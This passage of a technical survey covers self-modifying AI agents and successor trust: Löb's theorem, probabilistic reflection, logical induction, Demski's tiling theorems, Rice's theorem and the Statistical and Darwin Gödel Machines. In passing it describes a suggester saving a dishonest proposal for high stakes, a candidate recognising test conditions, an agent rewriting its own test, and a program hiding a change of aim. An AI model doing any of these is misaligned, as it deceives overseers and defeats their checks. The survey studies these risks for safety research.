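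This derivation also allows the endless wait. If the goal is to press the button, each agent may activate the next one instead, since the next will either press it or have a proof about the one after it. If every agent does this, nobody presses the button. Weaver's safety theorem covers any finite number of layers, but the κs are not finite numbers in the ordinary sense. He describes the solution as nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists for the delegation problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it.

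### Logics of knowledge and belief

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) removes one of the facts about provability that Löb's proof uses. Game theorists and computer scientists often describe an agent's knowledge and belief with modal logics, in which an operator such as K stands for "the agent knows that". The standard versions include positive introspection, the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. This is the counterpart of □φ → □□φ, which gave line 5 of Löb's proof. Ahrenbach shows that the standard logics become inconsistent once an agent can consider self-referential sentences.

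Ahrenbach's two alternatives drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief, but still require knowledge to be true and beliefs to be consistent. In one version, an agent may believe something only if it can regard itself as possibly knowing it. The other requires only that the agent's evidence leave this possibility open. Ahrenbach gives a small model in which the counterpart of Löb's theorem fails, so it cannot be derived from his axioms.

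That result is not enough to make the logics safe. Let δ be a sentence that amounts to "the agent does not know δ". If the agent knew δ, then δ would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know δ, which means δ is true. This proves δ, and in these logics an agent knows every theorem, so the agent knows δ, which is a contradiction. The proof does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences, but his logics are consistent only if they exclude δ.

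This argument does not apply to the belief operator, because beliefs in these logics may be false. For the same reason, a successor's belief that an action is safe gives its parent no proof that the action is safe. A proof-based agent also could not simply drop positive introspection, because checking a proof is a calculation that any theory containing PA can repeat. The logics do not yet address self-modification, because they do not describe actions or successors.

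### Comparing the repairs

For a goal about avoiding disaster, Fallenstein's true theories and parametric polymorphism are the best of these repairs. The true theories let an agent reason about all future steps at once, but the successors follow a one-way order, so a faulty successor cannot approve restoring its parent from a backup. Parametric polymorphism allows this because both agents use the same theory, but they can only guarantee each other safety for κ−1 steps. Fallenstein and Soares called the true theories promising but considered the general problem open.

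| Repair | Strength of later agents' theories | Truth on the standard numbers | Trust in an identical copy | Goals covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's descent | Falls slightly each time, but never below PA with reflection | No; every theory proves ZF inconsistent | No, only in an agent with the next theory | Any goal in form; reliable only for "never X" |
| Parametric polymorphism | Same theory throughout | Yes, for every standard value of κ | Yes, with κ reduced by one | Safety for κ steps |
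| Fallenstein's true theories | Falls slightly each time, but never below PA | Yes | No, only in an agent with the next theory | "Never X", and discounted utility that programs can compute |
| Willard's ISREF(A) | Same theory throughout, without a proof that every number has a successor | Yes, if A is PA | Yes, with limits on "for all" | "X happens at some step"; "never X" only up to a named step |
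| Weaver's assertibility | Same theory throughout | Yes for arithmetic, if the base theory is true; the κs have no standard values | Yes for an assistant; a successor that acts needs the next κ | Goals in arithmetic, for an assistant's proofs; no reliable guarantee for successors that act |
| Ahrenbach's modal logics | Does not model successors | Inconsistent if δ is allowed | None | None |

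## Trust based on probability and expected utility

Most of these repairs still make the agent wait for a proof. People usually act on high confidence instead, and an agent that did the same might escape Löb's theorem. Line 6 of the theorem's ten-line proof combines two earlier proofs without any loss of certainty. Suppose instead that an agent trusts every statement to which it gives a probability of at least 0.99. If it gives 0.99 to "if A, then B" and 0.99 to A, the laws of probability guarantee only 0.98 for B, because the agent could be wrong about either. The counterpart of line 6 then guarantees only a probability of 0.98 for φ, which is below the agent's threshold, so line 7 no longer follows.

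Even if one proof that probabilistic self-trust is inconsistent fails, another might succeed, so somebody had to construct a system with this kind of trust to show that it is consistent.

### Almost knowing one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described such a system in 2013. It assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ of a language, and the language contains a symbol for P, so the agent can have beliefs about its own beliefs. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The language still cannot define its own truth, but it can describe its own probabilities almost perfectly. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) gives the reflection principle as

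if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The P outside the quotation is the probability the agent actually assigns, and P('φ') is the agent's own term for that probability. If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.7, it is certain that its probability for rain lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001.

Yudkowsky tests the principle on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the agent gave the sentence a probability of 0.2, the principle would make the agent certain that its probability was below 0.3, so it would have to give the sentence 1 instead. If the agent gave it 0.5, it would be certain that its probability was above 0.3 and would have to give the sentence 0. The only consistent probability is exactly 0.3. In that case, the principle makes the agent certain that its probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but lets it stay uncertain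 whether its probability is below 0.3. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability is slightly below 0.3, so it gives the sentence a probability of 0.3.

The proof that a single assignment can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It pairs each assignment of probabilities with the set of all assignments that would be certain of the correct intervals for it. The theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, but provides no way to find it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he and his coauthors had no method for computing the probabilities and no worked example of a self-modifying agent that used them. No program can compute them, because an assignment of this kind gives 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. A program that computed it even roughly could separate the two groups, which logicians have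 shown is impossible.

The reflection principle also makes the agent certain of a false sentence about itself. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) is 1, which makes G false. By the principle, the agent is also certain that its probability for G is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. It therefore believes that this probability falls short of 1 by an amount smaller than every ordinary fraction, which requires nonstandard numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses G to prove that every probability assignment that satisfies the principle gives probability zero to the theories that describe only standard numbers.

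G also shows that the agent cannot believe its own reflection principle. Suppose the principle and the ordinary laws of probability both held inside the agent's beliefs. Since the agent is certain of G, it believes that its probability for G is less than 1. The principle would then imply that the agent is certain of this fact, which is G itself, so its probability for G would be 1, a contradiction. The agent must therefore assign probability 0 to the principle and the laws of probability holding together. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves this result, which ended a plan to build up an agent's self-trust from a small positive probability. The result resembles the Löbian obstacle for a self-improving agent, because the designers can see that a successor with the same logic obeys the principle, but the parent agent cannot use that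 fact.

The principle is not enough to guarantee good decisions. One reader of the 2013 draft imagined an agent that can either take $5 or choose a bet that pays $10 unless a particular sentence is true. The agent gives the sentence a probability of 0.1, so the bet is worth $9. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the principle doesn't limit its beliefs about what would happen if it chose the bet. It can believe that the sentence would then probably be true, which would make the bet worth less than $5, so it takes the $5, as it expected.

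### The button with probabilities

Fallenstein found that agents using Christiano's logic can fall into the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a simpler version of the paradox that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the device. In this version, agent i must press the button if the oracle assigns a probability below 1 to some later agent pressing it. Otherwise, agent i may take any action.

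Let B(i) be the claim that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Suppose the oracle gave some B(i) a probability below 1. B(i+1) is no more probable than B(i), so agent i would have to press the button, which would make B(i) certain. The oracle must therefore give every B(i) a probability of 1, so no agent has to press. The oracle can be certain of a future press even in a world where no agent ever presses.

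Reflective oracles also leave out the difficulty that the Vingean principle describes, which limits their use for studying successors. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski says they permit a kind of prophecy, because a program can look ahead to the output of any program, including its own. A parent that can do this does not need to trust its successor.

### A market in mathematical statements

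Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces perfect beliefs with ones that a program can compute and that improve over time. These beliefs are the prices in a market that sells shares in mathematical statements. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, and its price on day n is the market's probability for φ on that day, written Pₙ(φ). The traders are programs that run reasonably fast, and for any simple pattern, some of them will notice it. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

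For example, suppose that each day the market must price the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7, long before anybody can calculate it. If no fast program can find a pattern in these digits, the prices approach 0.10. If they stayed at 0.20, a trader could grow rich by selling shares every day. Once someone has calculated a digit, the price of the claim about it moves towards 0 or 1.

Demski and colleagues contrast logical induction with the usual defence of probability theory, in which a bookmaker can extract money from anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability. The bookmaker knows all the logical consequences of those beliefs, but real agents don't, so logical induction requires only that nobody can easily take their money.

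The market handles Yudkowsky's sentence much as Christiano's system does. The price on day n of "the price of this statement on day n is below 0.30" approaches 0.30 as n grows. Unlike in Christiano's system, a program can calculate the prices, although the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

Garrabrant and his colleagues also proved a form of self-trust. Take a list of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... that a fast program can write out, and let f(n) be some day later than n. Then

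Eₙ[φₙ · I(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p · Eₙ[I(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)]

Eₙ is the market's expectation on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. I is 0 if the later price is at or below p, and rises gradually to 1 as that price climbs slightly above p. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing as n grows". Suppose today's market assigns a 50 per cent chance to tomorrow's price for φ being well above 0.90. It should then assign a probability of at least about 0.45 to this happening and φ being true. Given only that the later price will be above 0.90, today's probability for φ should therefore be at least about 0.90.

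The gradual rise of I is essential. Consider the statement "the later price of this statement is at most 0.30". The statement is false whenever its later price is above 0.30, so with a sharp cut-off the market's current judgment should completely contradict its later price in those cases. But the later price ends up extremely close to 0.30, so I is almost 0 in these cases and the disagreement has little weight.

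This is much closer to what a self-improving agent needs than anything PA can prove about itself. The market trusts conclusions it has not yet reached, and it doesn't get weaker from day to day. But the theorem describes a limit and gives no date by which the error must be small, so a designer can't use it to determine whether the agent may safely rewrite itself on day 1,000. The theorem also covers only beliefs, while a designer must also be able to trust a successor's actions.

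### An action proposed only on tails

Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight. An action pays $50 if the coin shows heads and $10 if it shows tails, so it is worth $30 on average. The fallback pays $20. A0 is a successor that works like the suggester–verifier design but uses expected values instead of proofs. It takes any proposed action that it values at $20 or more, so it would take this one.

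The suggester, however, has seen the coin, and it proposes the action only on tails. On heads it proposes nothing, and A0 collects the $20 fallback. On tails A0 takes the action and gets $10. A0 therefore earns $15 on average, less than it would get by always taking the fallback. A0 valued the action correctly given what it knew about the coin, and a parent that checked the valuation would have agreed. The parent would still be wrong to infer that A0's actions are worth at least $20 on average.

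A proof doesn't have this weakness. If A0 had a proof from true axioms that the action pays at least $20, the action would pay that much on both heads and tails, whatever the suggester's reasons for showing the proof. An expected value is an average over cases, so a suggester who knows more than A0 about which case holds can suggest the action only in the bad ones.

A0 could protect itself by treating the proposal as evidence. Suppose it thinks that some suggesters propose the action only on tails and others only on heads. If q is the probability that this suggester proposes only on tails, a proposal is worth 50(1 − q) + 10q dollars, and A0 should accept if q is at most 0.75. This reasoning is sound, but it requires A0 to model the suggester, and the suggester may be far cleverer than A0.

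The coin could equally be a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even, which the suggester has computed and A0 has not. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors helps A0 little here, because it covers lists that a fast program can write out, and this suggester chooses its proposals after a calculation that may be too slow for any such program. If A0 sees the results of many proposals, it can learn that they usually pay $10. But a suggester could make a thousand honest proposals and save the dishonest one for when the stakes are high.

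Another way to avoid the problem is to remove the suggester and let the agent choose the best of all its available actions by a known rule. The parent then has to trust only the rule and the beliefs that go into it.

### Trust as the absence of a wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues take this approach. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, and trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications. The definition also applies between people and machines. For example, an AI system that trusts its programmers in this sense would not prefer to stop them from shutting it down.

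The agents in their theorems follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. In the standard example, a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays $100, but only to those who would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is only a loss, and an agent that has updated its beliefs will refuse. If that agent had foreseen the situation, it would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. A UDT agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

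Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. For this version, Demski and colleagues need one assumption, Policy Fairness, under which two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour, whether or not the agent modifies itself along the way. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The two are therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

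Some assumption like Policy Fairness is unavoidable, because the world might reward agents for rewriting themselves. Policy Fairness fails in the $100 bargaining game, where an agent gains by changing the utility function that its rival can see. The theorem also allows ties, so harmless-looking barnacles can still be added.

The authors themselves find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision in advance, so the earlier agent never has to trust a choice made by a later one. A real agent has to do new thinking in new situations.

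Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, does decide one observation at a time. When it observes o, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

E(u | my response to o is a)

where u is its utility and E uses the beliefs it started with. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose that an experimenter asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its other self presses red, green is worth $3 to it and red is worth $3.50. It presses red, and it would gladly rewrite itself to press green on both occasions.

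To exclude such cases, the authors first assume Policy Coordination, which says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each response in that policy must also look at least as good to the agent as its own response. With Policy Fairness, this implies that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But Policy Coordination comes close to assuming the conclusion. The authors say the agent now trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

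### Trusting a choice that the agent cannot predict

Their main theorem makes the agent reason about how it will decide. Suppose that at dusk the greenhouse agent could rewrite its code so that it will open the vents at dawn, whatever it would otherwise have chosen. Five assumptions imply that it does not strictly prefer to do this:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A rewrite fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a rewrite.
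- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Rewriting is worth the same as going through the motions of rewriting, if the agent were already going to open the vents at dawn. The authors picture a robot that pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits so well that no onlooker can tell.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions for dusk and dawn. The agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the dawn action to a search for that best pair, without knowing what the search will pick.
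- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the action its ordinary rule would choose at dawn is also the dawn half of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow its ordinary rule at dawn, though it may not know which action the rule will select.

The proof then compares the value of the rewrite with the value of leaving the code alone. Suppose fixing "open the vents" at dawn is worth 0.70, and the best pair of actions the agent could name is worth 0.75. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth no more than the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, leaving the dawn action to the search is worth at least 0.75. The remaining two assumptions let the agent replace that search with its own future decision. Leaving its code alone is therefore worth at least 0.75, so the rewrite offers no gain.

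This agent satisfies the Vingean principle in one respect, because it doesn't know what it will do at dawn. But Demski and colleagues point out that Faith in Joint Argmax requires it to know how good the unknown action will be. They compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding it, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent must also have expectations about its own expectations, which raises again the difficulties with Christiano's system.

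All of these values are the agent's own estimates, so an agent that overestimates the quality of its later decisions satisfies the assumption as well as one that judges them correctly. An overconfident agent with a bad decision procedure would therefore also choose not to modify itself. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent sees no reason to change itself, but whether its confidence is justified depends on its beliefs.

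The limits on rewriting are also severe. Each rewrite is certain to work and changes only one response, whereas a new planning routine would change nearly all of them. The authors expect to relax these limits but not to remove them. A learning agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any moment most of the consequences have yet to happen.

They hope to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction. But updateless agents rely on their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are almost arbitrary. Such an agent would need to use its later conclusions whenever they help, and keep to its original view only when it has a reason to. Nobody has yet found the right conditions for choosing between them. One difficulty is that a complete description of the agent's beliefs is too large a statement for the logical inductor's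 market to have priced.

### Later versions of the theorem

Demski has continued to use probability. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he says he lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need fewer suspicious-looking solutions. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a proof about every action.

*Communication & Trust* (2025) is a follow-up paper that Demski calls an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust project update* (2026). The earlier theorems assumed a special class of self-modifying actions that always work, while the new paper lets any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its own processor by walking into a wall.

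*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the assumption that Demski and colleagues criticised most. It lets the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount ε and shows that this error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent prefers a rewrite by at most ε. Under further conditions, the average error tends to zero for an agent that learns from repeated decisions.

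One of these conditions is that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no information about its choice in another. The agent can do without this condition if it commits to trying every pair of actions repeatedly, but less and less often. It never has to try a rewrite, because by Fine-Grained Fairness it can test the outward imitation instead. But the model assumes that each pair of actions always has the same average reward, so a disastrous experiment does no lasting damage. This assumption is reasonable for a game that restarts each round, but not for a greenhouse, where a bad experiment can kill the crop.

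The guarantee also holds only on average over time. An agent that strongly preferred to rewrite itself on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy it, because the share of such days approaches zero. If rewrites are permanent, a single one is enough to remove the property the designers wanted to keep.

Demski's work has moved closer to current AI development. According to the page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a research training programme, he now studies when one of two logical inductors should trust the other. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other represents the progress of AI.

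### Bounding how fast goals change

All of these theorems are about agents that leave themselves as they are. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, expects advanced systems to revise their goals and looks for ways to limit the revisions. He gives the system an extra goal about its goals, which he calls a metagoal. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal is to keep

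d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

for some number c below 1. Each change must be smaller than the one before by at least this factor. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.9, all the changes together add up to less than 10, and the goals settle down. A theorem about contractions, functions that bring points closer together, suggests that the system as a whole will approach a stable pattern. Goertzel sketches the arguments and does not offer full proofs.

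In more flexible versions, the system may also revise the metagoal, and even the measure d, provided that these changes shrink too. Another version is meant to produce a steady pace of change. It sets a target for how far the goals may vary over a given period, and the system must get closer and closer to that target.

Goertzel lists many ways the scheme could fail. The system might spend too little effort on the metagoal, later modifications might work around it, or rare events might cause large jumps. Even without these failures, he expects small changes to continue, because outside disturbances would keep them from shrinking to zero.

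Even small changes matter, because the condition compares each set of goals with the previous one and never with the original. A thousand changes of size 0.01 in the same direction add up to 10, as much as the whole series in the example above. To limit the total, designers would also have to bound the distance from G(0).

The designers would also need a good measure, d, of the distance between goals. "Grow as many tomatoes as possible" and "report as many tomatoes as possible" differ by one word, so a measure based on wording would put them close together. A measure based on behaviour would also put them close together while the agent reports honestly. To put the two goals far apart, the designers have to build their own view of which differences matter into d, and this is as hard to specify as the goal itself.

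## Checking self-modifications when proof is unavailable

Goertzel's metagoal works only if something can measure how far a rewrite would move the agent's goals. Designers who rely on tests or statistics instead of proof also need a way to check what a new version will do. Rice's theorem (1953), raised earlier as a worry about Gödel machines, seems to rule out any such check that is both automatic and always right.

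### Rice's theorem and self-modification

A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input. "Never opens the vents more than 40 per cent" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines of code" is not. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

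To see why, suppose that such an algorithm exists, that a program which never gives an output lacks the property, and that some program q has it. Anyone could then find out whether a program M halts on an input w by writing a new program that treats every input y as follows:

1. It runs M on w and ignores the result.
2. If M halts, it runs q on y and returns q's output.

If M halts on w, the new program behaves exactly like q and has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never gives an output and lacks the property. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. If a program that never gives an output has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

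Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to agents that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be a computable rule that turns any program x into its successor Φ(x), and let P be a safety property. No algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The proof makes three assumptions:

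- P is semantic, and a program that never gives an output does not have it.
- Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike, however different their code.
- Φ turns the silent program into an unsafe one, and it also turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Because the successor's behaviour depends only on x's behaviour, keeping its status under the rewrite is a semantic property of x. The silent program has this property and at least one safe program lacks it, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide the property for every program.

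The theorem does not imply either of Gumbau Mezquita's conclusions: that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next rewrite, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rewrite Φ keeps the answer to input 0 but deletes all the others. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present program is safe also knows that its successor will be unsafe. The undecidable question in this example is whether the present program is safe.

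Some other rules do make the successor's safety undecidable. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and Φ makes each successor run the old program on input 1 before answering. A safe program then has a safe successor exactly when the original program halts on input 1, and no algorithm can decide this for all safe programs.

But a checker can succeed with a simpler rule. If no rewrite can change the code that keeps the greenhouse vents between 20 and 40 per cent open, the rest of the code can keep changing indefinitely, and one short proof covers every version. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem need not apply if the agent chooses from a small fixed set of changes, though the agent would then lose some capacity for self-improvement.

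The paper makes a better case against testing. Suppose that at stage t the tests cover inputs 0 to t. A program can give the right answer on all of those inputs and a wrong answer on every later one, and its successor can do the same at stage t+1. Every version then passes all its tests but is unsafe. This argument applies only to checks of a program's outputs. A verifier that reads code can establish, without testing any inputs, that a program which returns 30 for every input never returns more than 40.

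Gumbau Mezquita also argues that appointing a second AI to supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor needs a supervisor too. That argument assumes each supervisor is as general as the system it supervises and also rewrites itself. Neither is true of the verifier in the suggester–verifier design.

### Choosing successors that can be verified

Because an agent picks its own successors, its checker does not have to be right about every program. The agent can reject every program whose safety it cannot establish, including many safe ones, and still have useful programs left. For example, it can replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one after proving that both return the same output for every list.

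Program verification offers much more powerful methods. To check a new vent controller, the agent can divide the greenhouse's possible states into a finite number of regions, such as one-degree bands for each vent setting. For each region, it lists every region the greenhouse could enter next under the new controller, and possibly some it couldn't. A program then searches the list for a path that leads to 45 degrees. If there is no such path, the controller is safe. Otherwise the agent rejects the controller, even though it might still be safe. Engineers have used such methods on large and complicated systems.

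Some researchers familiar with this work think the restriction does little harm. They argue that the Löbian obstacle affects only a naive kind of proof, which tries to show that a successor is safe because it will act only on proofs. In their view, an agent that studied its successor's code in detail would not need that argument. When they asked for a concrete system that runs into the obstacle, defenders of the work on Löb's theorem could offer only toy models.

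The defenders replied that they worried the agent would reject the successors it most needed. Undecidability had never been their concern, and they could accept an agent that rejected some safe successors. The first agent may be able to check a vent controller line by line, but it cannot do that for its millionth successor, which a far cleverer version will have designed. At the start, the only available argument is that each version approves only safe successors, and that argument uses the reflection step. Temperature bands do not help, because they describe a controller, and the millionth successor will invent controllers of its own.

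The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of successor. Detailed verification works well when the parent can describe everything the successor might do, but badly when the parent wants a successor because it will find designs the parent cannot. For example, an agent confined to vent settings between 20 and 40 per cent stays safe through any number of rewrites but never builds a better greenhouse.

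The critics and defenders also disagree about how much confidence each rewrite requires. People reason fairly reliably about themselves and one another without any axioms, so the critics expect a machine could too. The defenders imagine a simulated human brain making billions of changes to itself. They think that with ordinary human care it would either end up with different values or stop early because it could not be sure enough of the next change.

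### Tens of changes instead of billions

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that a system's original designers need to worry about tens of changes at most, not billions. He points out that ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then its ability to design AI has grown so much that the earlier work is obsolete. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per change, ten changes carry a total risk of about 1 per cent.

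Each of the ten would be a package of many small changes, and packaging alone does not make them safer. But Christiano argues that faults in related changes tend to occur together, so the total risk is smaller than the sum of the individual risks. The old version can also watch the new one at work before handing over. He estimates that waiting until the improvements total 30 per cent before installing any of them slows progress by less than a quarter.

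His main argument is that the value of a successor is just one more quantity to estimate. An agent that shares its designers' values and estimates things as well as they do will judge a proposed successor about as well as they would, and will be as cautious as the stakes require. Stable self-improvement will therefore probably be solved on the way to human-level AI, or else the designers can leave it to such an AI. He worries most about faults that change a program's aim but leave it working almost as intended, because the program might then have a reason to hide the change. He thinks such very specific faults are probably much easier to avoid than faults in general.

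Fallenstein's reply, *trustworthy automated philosophy*, accepts much of this. It describes a plan in which people build an agent as good as they are at the mathematical and philosophical questions involved. The agent improves itself tens of times, and the much more capable result then works out a method of decision-making reliable enough for unlimited self-improvement. Fallenstein doubts that designers could be confident that the first agent pursues the goals they gave it and will reason well about problems unlike any they have tested it on.

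Yudkowsky at first thought that most of this could be settled by having the agent prove fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians spend a month reviewing them. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems does not test every kind of reasoning the agent will need, such as how to reinterpret its goals when its basic picture of the world turns out to be wrong. No one can watch a hundred runaway self-improvements and count how many go well, either.

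Christiano's argument is convincing if we assume, as he does, that the agent already has the right values and good judgement. It gives a reason to work on values and judgement before Löb's theorem, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a particular agent has them.

### Sharing out an allowance for error

An agent that tests its changes instead of proving them safe faces the accumulating risk that made designers want proof. The Statistical Gödel Machine keeps the total chance of an error below a limit that the designers choose. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, define the utility U of a version as its average score, between 0 and 1, over a fixed distribution of test cases. Adopting a candidate is an error if the candidate's U is no higher than that of the current version. The agent handles each change as follows:

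1. A proposer suggests changes, and the agent may try them out on development data.
2. The agent picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the statistical test.
3. Before seeing any results, it sets aside part of the error allowance for this test.
4. It scores both versions on newly drawn cases, and adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that part of the allowance.
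5. It counts that part as spent, whether or not the candidate passed.

If the total allowance is δ, the agent can give the kth test

α_k = δ / (k(k+1))

With δ = 0.05, the first test may wrongly pass a useless candidate with probability 0.025, the second with probability about 0.0083 and the third with probability about 0.0042. The infinite series of these probabilities adds up to 0.05. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below 5 per cent over any number of tests. If the scoring rule never changes, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that every change the agent adopts raises U.

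Later tests need more evidence, but the increase is modest. Suppose a candidate improves the average score by 0.05, and the designers want a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 9,500 paired scores are enough for the first candidate and about 20,100 for the hundredth.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 histories of 40 proposals each, in which an agent chose settings for a routine that calculates integrals. An agent that adopted whatever did well on eight trial cases made at least one bad change in 76.5 per cent of the histories. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and had a higher final success rate, 77.66 per cent against the other agent's 75.82 per cent, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. With a stricter standard of accuracy, both agents avoided errors and reached the same success rate, so the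 Statistical Gödel Machine's extra evaluations brought no benefit.

Sharing the allowance has not yet shown a clear practical advantage over testing each change separately at the 5 per cent level. In the integral experiment, separate tests also produced no errors and used slightly fewer resources. In four simulations with artificial data, sharing the allowance cut the proportion of histories with an error from 3.35–3.95 per cent to 0.15–0.20 per cent. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference, and it also led the agent to reject more good changes, so final utility was lower in all four simulations. Sharing the allowance does provide a guarantee that holds however many changes the agent tries.

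Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier through two rounds of proposals. The first candidate used a lower learning rate. On 25,000 randomly drawn images, it correctly classified 3,941 that the old version got wrong and misclassified 954 that the old version got right, so the system adopted it. In the second round these counts were 401 and 405, and the system kept its current version. On images set aside for a final check, accuracy had risen from 65.36 to 77.35 per cent. The 2026 revision of the paper no longer counts several earlier learning gains as certified, because the available records and bounds do not support the certificates.

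If each test can use only a fixed number N of yes-or-no observations, then under suitable conditions such an agent will, with probability 1, adopt only finitely many changes. This is because the chance of adopting the kth candidate is at most 2^N times α_k, and these chances have a finite sum. An agent in the descending chain of theories also runs out of approvals, though for a different reason. For N = 512, the bound is far too large to matter in practice, and an agent that can gather more evidence for each successive test may be able to keep adopting changes indefinitely.

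The guarantee covers the average score on the chosen test cases. A greenhouse routine that raises the average crop by 5 per cent but burns the building down once in a million days could therefore pass. Wu and colleagues state that they do not bound catastrophic losses. Their comparison also covers only the two versions as they stand, whereas the original Gödel machine's target theorem covers everything that would follow from the switch.

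Freezing the candidate before drawing new cases prevents the proposer from fitting it to those cases, but the proposer can still build a candidate that recognises test conditions and behaves differently elsewhere.

The agent also must not be able to rewrite the test. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of how much allowance has been used in a protected layer, and any change to that layer needs a separate justification. The original Gödel machine had no such layer. Wu and colleagues describe two 2026 successors, SEA, which places similar tests inside a broader agent architecture, and Safe Harness, which analyses whether a system can generate good changes as well as certify them. Neither removes the need to decide what the score should measure.

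### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to itself and keeps a growing archive of the results, but the tests don't guarantee that a change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system can't be proved beneficial in practice. Even an extra tool may confuse a coding agent instead of helping it.

The archive begins with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its own test records, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the new agent to the archive if the code runs and the agent can still edit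 programs, even if the agent scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents can be useful because a feature that doesn't help now may become valuable in a later version. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, reports that some ancestors of the best agent performed worse than their own parents. A rule that accepted only proven improvements would have rejected those agents, unless the proofs took their later benefits into account.

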